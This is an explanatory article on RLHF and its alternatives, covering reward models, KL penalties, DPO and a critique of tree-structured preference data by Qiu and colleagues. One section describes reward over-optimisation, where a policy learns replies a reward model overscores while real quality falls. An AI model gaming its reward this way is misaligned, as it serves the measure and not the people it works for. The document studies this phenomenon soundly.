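# Alternatives to the standard RLHF pipeline: how preference data reaches a language model

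## The standard pipeline: from human comparisons to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. In its standard form, people compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to score replies in a way that fits those comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score well. They use RLHF because people can recognise a good reply fairly easily, even though it is very hard to define one in a formula.

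*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) traces RLHF from TAMER, a 2008 system that learned a reward from people's scores of a program's actions, through a 2017 experiment with Atari games, to its first use on language models in 2019. The version that became standard is OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail. Most later alternatives keep some of its steps and remove others.

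### Demonstrations, then comparisons

OpenAI started from GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next piece of text. Such a model continues a document, which is often different from answering a question. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a snippet of code and asked what one of its lists was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer.

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, deals with this by training the model to imitate human-written answers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with them. The resulting model already behaves more or less like an assistant. A language model in training is usually called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The model from this first step later serves as the fixed reference policy, from which the final model should not stray too far.

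In the second step, the contractors ranked replies instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller put between four and nine replies in order. A ranking of four replies yields six preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the pairs outnumber the prompts by roughly ten to one. The switch was practical because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

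Comparisons are cheap to collect, but they don't record why an annotator preferred one reply to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One reply is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that this was correct at the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second, but the data doesn't show whether that was because it was right, because it was longer, or because of the polite caveat.

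Besides comparing replies, InstructGPT's labellers rated each one from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as invented facts, harmful advice and failure to follow the instruction. The reward model's training loss used only the order of the replies, and the researchers dropped ties. Other projects also discard strength of preference. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, which the developers reduced to a binary label. Because a label only compares replies, the preferred one may still be wrong.

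Comparisons don't record why labellers preferred one reply to another, and this omission can affect the finished model. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes offering several possible answers to a simple question that had only one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility. If they were right, labellers preferred hedged replies where doubt was appropriate, and training on those preferences taught the model to hedge even where it was not.

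### Fitting a score to the comparisons

The reward model learns from these comparisons to score any reply, including replies no labeller has read. To build one, OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts text with an output that gives a single score.

Linking scores to verdicts takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then

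P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

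If the reward model scores the preferred reply one point above the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the preferred reply one point below, the loss is about 1.31, and the gradient raises that reply's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change it. The absolute level of a reward is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

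The reward models predicted the labellers' preferences decently but far from perfectly. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, the models predicted the preferences of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. These figures look better given that the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Each reply gets one score regardless of who judged it, so the score doesn't record disagreement between judges. An 80% win rate for A over B might mean that everybody mildly prefers A, or that four-fifths of people are certain of A and one-fifth are certain of B. The Bradley-Terry fit is the same in both cases. InstructGPT's data could seldom have distinguished them anyway, because most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each to limit costs.

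Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how fitting the reward model handles disagreement. They call anything that influences a verdict but is absent from the reward model's input "hidden context"; the annotator's identity is the obvious example. They proved that, given unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any scores, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. The people running the training are therefore using a voting rule that they didn't explicitly choose.

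Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from other content, and the remaining 20% gain ten units from hearing about the grant. On average, the grant information is worth 2 units per user and the other content 0.8. But users vote four to one against the grant information, so it scores lower by log 4, or about 1.4 points. Majority-style counting does little harm when users differ over tone, but a good deal when a minority has much more at stake.

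### Tuning the policy against the score

The last step uses no new human labels. OpenAI took about 31,000 more prompts from its customers, had the policy reply to them, scored the replies with the reward model, and adjusted the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. It made these adjustments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The setup is simpler than usual for reinforcement learning because each episode consists of one prompt, one reply and one reward.

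Training the policy only to maximize reward would work badly even with a flawless reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring reply. The reward model is also flawed, because its scores are accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If the policy moves far from that text, the scores mean very little.

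The standard remedy is a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over replies y sampled from the policy π, where π₀ is the reference policy. For each prompt, training maximises

(average of r(y) over replies from π) − β · KL(π, π₀).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for diverging from the reference model. InstructGPT used 0.02, though that figure means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

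This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting the solution back in, one can rewrite the objective for any policy as β log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the solution. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same.

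Take a prompt with only three possible replies, and let β be 1.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to 2.79, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the fifth. Reply C, at first the least likely, is now the most likely, though A still has some probability. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35 with a KL penalty of 0.32, for a net value of 1.03. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net value of 0.39, which is less than the unchanged model's 0.7. With β at 0.1, the optimum gives C a probability above 99.9%. With β at 10, the probabilities hardly change, ending at 0.46 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.23 for C.

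Two properties of the formula matter for everything built on it. If two replies to a prompt have equal reward, the optimal policy keeps the relative odds they had under the reference policy. A reply with zero probability under the reference policy also stays at zero however high its reward, so the optimum only redistributes probability among replies the model could already produce.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Physicists have long known the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it by the mid-2000s. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

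The formula for the optimal policy is known, but it contains Z, a sum over every possible reply to a prompt. A real prompt has too many possible replies to compute this sum, so the standard pipeline uses reinforcement learning. PPO samples replies and uses them to adjust the policy towards the optimum, without computing the optimum itself.

OpenAI ran this step on policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Scores on public language benchmarks fell in early runs, so the researchers mixed in some ordinary next-word training, which reversed most of the decline. Labellers then preferred replies from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. The tuning run for the largest model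 took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### When the score stops tracking quality

The weak point is that the policy trains against a reward model, which only estimates human preferences. With enough optimisation, the policy will learn to produce replies that the reward model scores too highly, and the score will keep rising while real quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

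Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy hardly beat chance.

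Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty partly to limit over-optimisation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, it acted like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner along the same curve, and its gold score was no higher at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their training settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits the damage a poor reward model can do without improving the reward signal.

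*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Extra optimisation therefore stops helping once the budget exceeds that logarithm. Extra data helps slowly. In the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about 40%. Experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, fitted the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is the less certain part of the formula. In both studies, a model also stood in for the human judges, and people may be inconsistent in ways that a fixed model is not.

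InstructGPT's recipe is no longer the default. According to Lambert, much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI models, and since 2024 developers have freely added, swapped and removed stages. Panchenko notes in *RLHF without RL* that new data enters the original recipe only through the supervised fitting of the reward function. Oddly, the reinforcement learning that follows is the most elaborate part of the procedure, yet it uses only information the developers already have. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the tuned model's replies, as OpenAI did to some extent, but that requires another round of labelling. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. If a shorter method like this can convey the same preferences to the policy, some steps of the standard pipeline may be unnecessary.

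## The claim that RLHF methods share one information layout

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods of learning from preferences move information along the same route, including DPO, which appears to bypass the reward model. Human judgements go into a reward model, and a policy comes out of it. They call such a route an information topology, which they define as "the layout of the information flow in the algorithmic process".

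They use the term at two scales. The large-scale layout is the whole pipeline, from people to the finished policy. The small-scale layout is the structure of the comparison data, meaning which replies people compare and how those replies relate to one another. They criticize the large-scale layout, but their remedy changes the small-scale one.

Qiu and colleagues argue that RLHF faces a trilemma, because current methods can't let developers cover many kinds of task, pay for few labels, and get good behaviour across all of those tasks at once. A developer who can afford 20,000 comparisons and spreads them evenly over a hundred kinds of task has only 200 for each. Gao and colleagues' reward models hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. How serious this shortage is depends on how much a reward model learns about one task from comparisons on another. Qiu and colleagues attribute the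 whole trilemma to reward models that generalise too little.

Qiu and colleagues credit the trilemma to Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), who list its parts as separate problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers with finite budgets must trade the quality of feedback against its cost, richer forms of feedback take more effort, and reward models can generalise badly even from correct labels. Qiu and colleagues don't prove that their three goals conflict, so the trilemma is best read as a summary of experience, and a reward model that generalised better would ease it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use "trilemma" for a different conflict, between representing diverse values, keeping the computation feasible and withstanding attacks or changed conditions.

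### RLHF as an autoencoder

Qiu and colleagues picture RLHF as an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Human preference is the input, the reward model is the code, and the tuned policy is the reconstruction. For simplicity, they fix a single prompt.

The process starts from a distribution p_H, which gives the probability of each possible reply from an idealised person whose behaviour perfectly matches collective human preferences. The paper leaves the question of what p_H is to social choice theory. It uses p_H to define a human reward r_H, with p_H(y) proportional to exp(r_H(y)/β). (The main text multiplies by β and the appendix divides, but only division fits the theorem below, unless β is 1.) Suppose β is 1 and there are three possible replies, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under p_H.

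People then compare replies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 86% of the time. In the full version of the model, a person forms a noisy estimate of how much better one reply is than the other, and a binary label records only the sign of that estimate.

Fitting the reward model is the encoding step. With enough comparisons, the scores settle at about 1.79 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C, or at those numbers with the same constant added to each. Tuning the policy then decodes the scores. If the policy maximises its average score plus its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, its optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(score). This recovers the original distribution, with odds of 6 to 3 to 1.

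The analogy is loose in places. The two halves of an ordinary autoencoder are trained together to reduce the reconstruction error. In two-stage training, each half has its own loss, and the reconstruction error can't be measured because p_H isn't available for comparison. The reward model also isn't a compact code, since r_H and p_H determine each other up to a constant and converting one into the other loses no information.

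The set of comparisons limits how much information about people's preferences can reach the language model. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings each covered at most nine replies. Nine replies can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, and all the rankings together would fit in under 80 kilobytes. Anything else a reward model gets right about people's preferences comes from pretraining, demonstrations or generalisation. A method that dropped the reward model but kept the comparisons would have the same limit.

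### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Qiu and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 turns the worked example into a general statement. Write r_RM for the fitted score, π for the tuned policy and H(π) for its entropy. The theorem has two conditions:

- As the number of comparisons grows, the largest value of Var[r_RM(y₁) | r_RM(y₂)], over all pairs of replies, goes to zero. In words, the score of any one reply comes to fix the score of every other.
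- The policy exactly maximises (average of r_RM(y) over replies from π) + β · H(π).

Given both, the fitted score gaps converge to the human ones and the policy converges to the human distribution:

r_RM(y₁) − r_RM(y₂) → r_H(y₁) − r_H(y₂), and π(y) → p_H(y), uniformly over replies.

Qiu and colleagues begin their proof by treating the gap between two scores as independent of the lower-level score r_RM(y₂), so the variance of the gap equals the average conditional variance, which goes to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the gap differs from its mean by ε or more is at most the variance divided by ε². They take that mean to be the true human gap because they treat the reward model as a Bayesian estimate of r_H. For the policy, they use the exact optimum, exp(r_RM(y)/β)/Z. Because the set of replies is finite, small errors in the scores can cause only small errors in the probabilities.

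The result depends mainly on the step about the mean. A reward model that gave every reply a score of zero, whatever the data, would have no variance, so it would meet the condition on scores and still get every gap wrong. The result therefore assumes that the fit centres on the truth, which requires at least that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers' choices.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues had already proved the encoding half more directly in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023). If verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry rule and every pair of replies has some chance of coming up, the scores that minimise the usual loss satisfy exp(r(y)) ∝ p_H(y). They also simulated a case where the rule fails. One annotator likes iced coffee, another likes hot, and each verdict comes from one of them at random, with no record of which. A model fitted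 to the pooled verdicts learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

The same thing happened with text. A language model trained on the pooled judgements of two simulated annotators, one who favoured short sentences and one who favoured long ones, learned to write medium-length sentences. With a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model correctly learned to write both. More data would not fix the pooled case, because the error comes from assuming that there is only one annotator.

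Using p_H to describe both how an ideal person would write and how that person would choose between texts creates another problem. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so long texts have tiny probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues built an annotator from a language model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, it preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time, although its training sentences were all long. Real annotators slightly prefer longer texts.

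Theorem 3.1 also leaves out the reference policy. Dumoulin and colleagues show that with the usual KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to π₀(y) · p_H(y)^(1/β), where π₀ is the reference policy and p_H is the human distribution. In the example, if β is 1 and the reference policy gives A and B 0.2 each and C 0.6, the optimum is 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C, even with a perfect reward model.

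Qiu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02 in their own PPO runs. If the scores are log-odds, as they are after a Bradley-Terry fit, this coefficient raises p_H to the fiftieth power, and the optimal policy would choose A almost every time. PPO usually stops well short of the optimum, but the objective used in practice is clearly not designed to reproduce p_H faithfully.

The theorem is a consistency result, showing that the standard layout would converge to the correct answer given unlimited data, the right model of human choice and exact optimisation. It gives no reason to prefer or avoid another large-scale layout. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a layout with the same guarantee and no decoding step, in which the policy's log-probabilities serve directly as the scores. Qiu and colleagues build a more modest alternative. They have annotators compare replies that branch from a shared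 beginning, then fit a reward model and tune the policy as before, and they present the unchanged pipeline as an advantage. Their evidence is therefore about which comparisons to collect within the standard layout.

### Whether DPO and AI feedback stay inside

Qiu and colleagues say that their analysis applies unchanged to AI feedback and to DPO. For AI feedback, they argue that developers trust an AI labeller because tests have found its verdicts close to people's. This seems right about the layout, since the verdicts come from a different source but reach the policy in the same way. But the theorem would then guarantee a policy that matches the AI labeller's preferences, and how closely those resemble people's is a separate, empirical question. The same question applies to their own experiments, in which GPT-4 labelled about 20,000 pairs for each dataset and later judged the finished models.

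They argue that DPO implements the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, so results about the reward-model route carry over to it. The core mathematical claim is sound. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds. They also point out that RLHF makes two approximations. It replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each reply, and it relies on the reward model being accurate on new replies unlike those in its training data. DPO makes the first approximation but avoids the second.

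With limited data, DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model can produce different policies. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and the dataset contains three comparisons of that pair. There is about a 51% chance that all three favour A. If they do, fitting them perfectly would require an infinite gap between the two scores, and the corresponding optimal policy would never produce B, however strong the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice underfit such data, which keeps the gap finite and the policy closer to its reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection, though early stopping can replace some of it.

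Qiu and colleagues study how well preferences generalise from limited data, so a shared optimum under ideal conditions is weak grounds for applying their results to other methods. Their own experiments also give some reason to doubt that PPO and DPO are interchangeable. GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with those of the model before preference training. PPO with an ordinary reward model won 72% of the time in dialogue, 57% in school mathematics and 58% in summarising conversations, while DPO won 66%, 47% and 62%. The results differ, although training settings could explain gaps of this size and the gaps don't all favour the same method.

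The opposing view is that DPO removes a stage. Rafailov and colleagues present it as solving the RLHF problem with a single stage of policy training. Casper and colleagues define RLHF as combining feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. They therefore exclude methods that train on verbal feedback without a reward model, and the same definition would exclude DPO.

The opposing view is stronger, at least under Qiu and colleagues' own definition, which concerns the flow of information in the process, not the optimum. Two-stage training and DPO use the same preference data and, under ideal conditions, reach the same optimum, but the policy learns from different information. In two-stage training, it learns from a separate model's scores of replies that nobody has ever compared, whereas in DPO it learns only from the recorded pairs.

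### Where new information enters

Panchenko, writing for the blog track of the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference, notes that new data enters RLHF only when developers fit the reward model. In ordinary online reinforcement learning, a program learns something new from how its environment responds to its actions, whereas in RLHF the policy is in effect its own environment. Panchenko concludes that supervised learning and reinforcement learning are equivalent here in how information flows, which makes it less surprising that DPO can do without reinforcement learning. Panchenko still sees a use for reinforcement learning where there is a real environment to learn from, as in robotics or the use of software tools.

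This accounting is correct for a single pass with a frozen reward model. But a model with limited data and capacity may still learn more from one way of using the same labels than from another.

Casper et al. and Dumoulin et al. both describe repeated rounds of fresh labelling as the usual practice in RLHF. A pipeline with only one round collects no human judgements of the tuned policy's replies, so in this respect it is closer to DPO than to RLHF with repeated rounds.

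Whether a method has a reward model is therefore too coarse a test of its layout. Four questions describe a layout more usefully:

1. What do people supply? It may be choices between replies, written comments, or instructions for an AI labeller.
2. What stores the preferences on their way to the policy? It may be a reward model or only the dataset.
3. What signal reaches the policy? A score for a fresh reply is one kind, and a verdict on an old pair is another.
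4. Does anyone label the policy's new replies during training?

| Layout | People supply | Store | Signal to the policy | Labels on new replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline, one pass | Choices between replies | Comparisons, then a reward model | A score for each reply it samples | No |
| Standard pipeline, repeated | Choices between replies | Comparisons, then a refitted reward model | A score for each reply it samples | Yes, every round |
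| AI feedback, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments | Instructions for GPT-4 | GPT-4's verdicts, then a reward model | A score for each reply it samples | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Choices between replies | Comparisons only | The verdict on each recorded pair | No |

Comparing replies that branch from a shared beginning would leave every entry in this table as it is.

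## Comparing replies that branch from a shared beginning

In most preference datasets, the two replies in a pair come from separate runs of the model and may differ in every sentence. Qiu and colleagues instead have the model write replies that begin with the same text and then branch. They hope the reward model will generalise better from the same number of labels.

### Growing a tree of replies

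The prompt is the root of the tree. The model writes a complete reply, and a program cuts it into D segments, which form a path from the root to a leaf. The program then picks a node with fewer than B children, gives the model the prompt and all the text down to that node, and adds the model's new ending as another branch. Once every node above the bottom level has B children, the tree has B^D leaves. Each path from the root to a leaf contains a full reply, and two leaves picked at random make a preference pair. Qiu and colleagues call ordinary data "chain-based" because an independent reply is an unbranched path from the prompt.

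The researchers' own trees had two children per node and three levels, so a prompt had at most eight replies. The program let a reply branch only at punctuation such as a full stop, and only once the current segment had enough clauses. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, started at 1.4 so that openings would differ, and fell by 0.2 per level to keep the endings coherent. The program raised it slightly when two sibling branches were too similar. The chain replies all used a temperature of 1.2.

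One published example is a request for help with a strawberry smoothie. In the chain pair, one reply lists about 15 strawberries and blends in two rounds, while the other lists a cup of strawberries and blends everything at once. In the tree pair, both replies open with the same list of ingredients. One then blends the fruit, yoghurt and milk before adding the honey and blending again, and the other puts everything in together. GPT-4, which did the labelling, preferred the shorter reply in both pairs. A reward model trained on the chain pair can't tell whether the ingredients or the method decided the verdict, whereas in the tree pair it can only have been the method. (GPT-4's printed explanation is word for word the same for both pairs, so the example illustrates the format and not much else.)

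Most tree pairs have less in common than this one. In a full tree of eight leaves, the first split separates each leaf from four of its seven possible partners, so 57% of pairs share only the prompt. Another 29% share the first segment, and 14% share the first two. If all segments were the same length, the average pair would share 19% of its text. Based on the reply lengths that Qiu and colleagues report, the real figure is about 14%. Tree data therefore consists mostly of ordinary comparisons, with some between replies that share more text.

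### How a verdict spreads to other replies

To describe how a reward model infers the scores of replies that nobody has compared, Qiu and colleagues use a graph that they call an induced Bayesian network. Each possible reply to a prompt is a node, and there are two kinds of edge:

- A comparison edge joins two replies that someone has compared. It carries an estimate of the gap between their scores, with some noise.
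- An inductive-bias edge joins two replies whose scores a pretrained model would treat as related before seeing any comparisons, for instance because they mean nearly the same thing.

In their example, someone rates "Python is best language ever" about 10 points above the same statement about Java, and the Java statement about 5 points above the one about C. A reward model can then score the Python statement about 15 points above the C one, although nobody compared those two.

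Each step in such a chain of inference adds noise, and if the steps are independent, their variances add up. If a comparison has a variance of 3 and a step between similar replies has a variance of 0.5, a route with one comparison and a similarity step on either side has a variance of 4. Repeating the same comparison k times divides its variance by roughly k.

The inference distance between two replies is the lowest total variance along any route between them. Its average over random pairs of replies measures the quality of the whole dataset, and lower is better. The definition ignores the evidence from every other route, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. They also treat a trained reward model as roughly equivalent to an ideal reasoner working on this graph, an analogy their experiments don't test directly.

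The theory also uses a structural function, F(M), to measure how varied a task is. F(M) is the smallest distance d for which all the replies can be sorted into M groups of similar size with the average distance inside every group at or below d. Distances are measured using inductive-bias edges alone. With a single group, F(M) equals the spread of the whole task, written I. If F(M) falls as I·M^(−α) and α is 0.5, sorting the replies into 100 groups cuts the distance within groups to a tenth of I. Qiu and colleagues associate this power-law decline with the most diverse tasks and slower, logarithmic declines with simpler ones.

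### When the bounds favour trees

A route between two arbitrary replies alternates between trips within a group and jumps between groups, and each jump uses a comparison. Smaller groups shorten the trips, but the same number of comparisons must then connect more groups. In chain data, a jump lands at a random place in the next group, so the route needs another full trip before it can jump again. In tree data, leaves on the same part of a tree are already close together, so only the first and last trips are long. But the leaves cluster around fewer starting points, so some replies are further from the nearest comparison.

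Theorem 4.5 gives upper bounds on the mean inference distance for a dataset of n comparisons. The two kinds of data differ only for the most diverse tasks, where F(M) falls as I·M^(−α):

| Case | Bound for chain data | Bound for tree data |
|---|---|---|
| High variance: inference between similar replies stays noisy | I · (log n)^(1+α) / (n^α · log log n) | I · (log n)^(2α) / n^α |
| Low variance: that noise shrinks towards zero | I^(2/(2+α)) · n^(−α/(2+α)) | The chain bound times (log n)^(2α/(2+α)) |

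This comparison assumes 20,000 comparisons, about the number in the experiments, and ignores the unknown constants. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9, and the logarithm of that is 2.29. If α is 0.5, the tree bound in the high-variance case is lower by a factor of √9.9/2.29, or about 1.4. In the low-variance case, the chain bound is lower by a factor of 9.9^0.4, or about 2.5. Qiu and colleagues argue that limited human data puts developers in the high-variance case. That is plausible, but they measured neither the variance nor α for a real reward model, and if the low-variance case applies instead, choosing a tree raises the bound by a larger factor than it would have lowered it in the high-variance case.

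According to their abstract, trees reduce reward uncertainty "by up to" a factor on the order of log n / log log n, which would be 4.3 for 20,000 comparisons. The general factor in the high-variance case is (log n)^(1−α) / log log n, which approaches the abstract's figure only as α approaches zero. But n^α then hardly grows, so more comparisons would barely reduce the uncertainty with either kind of data. With α above about 0.64, the chain bound is lower at 20,000 comparisons even in the high-variance case. With α at 0.9, it is lower by a factor of 1.8, and the tree bound would not fall below it until the number of comparisons had more than a quadrillion digits.

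These ratios also compare upper bounds. The true uncertainty could be well below either bound, so a lower bound doesn't prove that a dataset is better. The theorem also assumes a single tree for one prompt, made of B subtrees with B leaves each. In the high-variance case with 20,000 comparisons, the proof allows B to be at most about 970, which gives nearly a million leaves. The trees in the experiments had eight leaves. The theorem is a reason to try tree data, but it can't be used to predict how much eight-leaf trees will help.

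### Results on dialogue, mathematics and summaries

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on open-ended dialogue, school mathematics problems from the GSM-8K dataset, and summaries of conversations. For each task, GPT-4 labelled a tree dataset and a chain dataset of about 20,000 pairs each. The policy for dialogue was Alpaca-7B, and the policies for the other two tasks were LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on each task. GPT-4 also judged the finished models.

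The model trained with tree data beat the one trained with chain data in 74% of comparisons in dialogue, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summaries, averaging 65%. The tree version also beat the model before preference training in 78%, 65% and 66% of comparisons, respectively, six to eight points more than the chain version did.

In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the tree version to the chain version 74% of the time, more than their results against a shared opponent would suggest. The tree version beat that opponent 78% of the time and the chain version 72%. If the Bradley-Terry model described GPT-4's verdicts, the tree version would beat the chain version about 58% of the time. The same calculation also gives 58% for the other two tasks, where the actual figures were 58% for summaries and 63% for mathematics. A small but consistent difference between the dialogue replies, such as brevity, might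 explain the gap if it decides close contests but matters less against a clearly worse model.

Mathematics provides the best evidence because answers can be checked without relying on GPT-4's preferences, although GPT-4 did label the training data. The starting model solved 36% of the GSM-8K test problems. DPO raised this to 41%, PPO with chain data to 43%, and PPO with tree data to 51%. The eight-point gap between tree and chain data is large, but Qiu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. Their separate chart of accuracy on the same task, with one attempt per problem, shows no value above 42%, and they don't explain the difference.

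Tree data may help a reward model judge the steps of a solution as well as its answer. In one example, Mary has 400 sheep, gives a quarter to her sister and then half of the rest to her brother. After one round of training with the tree reward model, the policy wrote several lines of meaningless algebra and then gave the correct answer, 150. After three rounds, its working was correct too. This is only one hand-picked problem, with no matching example from the chain version.

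A second set of tests used the reward models to select replies. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled between 4 and 512 replies from Alpaca-7B and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. With the tree reward model, the win rate over the original model kept rising as the number of samples grew, while extra samples made little difference with the chain reward model. The tree model's continued gains are encouraging because selecting from many samples usually exposes a poor reward model's errors, as Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation showed. The tree reward model also improved as its dataset grew from 21,000 to 85,000 comparisons, but the researchers didn't test chain data at the larger sizes.

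A tree also contains unfinished replies, which stop at an inner node. Two mixtures that included them gave worse results than using complete replies only, although unfinished replies are an easy source of extra pairs. In the first mixture, half of the pairs contained two complete replies, a quarter contained one complete and one unfinished reply, and a quarter contained two unfinished ones. The second had a third of each.

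Finally, shared openings can leave annotators with less to read. The average reply length was 301 in the chain data and 237 in the tree data after removing the shared text, a reduction of 21%. Part of that reduction did not come from sharing, since the tree replies averaged only 274 even with their openings included. Tree summaries averaged 177 with their openings and 151 without them, so annotators would read about as much as with the chain summaries, which averaged 152. Human annotators would also have to read the opening at least once to know whether an ending follows from it.

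### How far to trust the comparison

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data generated by the same model or a related one. Here GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the trained models, but the case is slightly different because the 7-billion-parameter models wrote the replies and GPT-4 only chose between them. Such a bias could inflate the gains over the starting model, but it should help the tree and chain versions about equally, since both learned from GPT-4's labels.

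Qiu and colleagues used the same template for labelling and judging, and it told GPT-4 to watch for verbose or redundant replies. The tree replies were also shorter in two of the three tasks. If the tree reward model learned a less noisy preference for brevity, GPT-4 would rate the tree version higher for that reason. This wouldn't explain the gain in mathematical accuracy, but it could explain some of the 74% result in dialogue.

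The tree and chain datasets also differed in sampling temperature, which was higher at the start of the tree replies and lower at the end. Some or all of the gain might therefore come from the more varied openings. A better control would sample independent replies with the same temperature schedule. Another useful test would vary the share of pairs with a common opening, since more than half of the pairs from a full tree have none.

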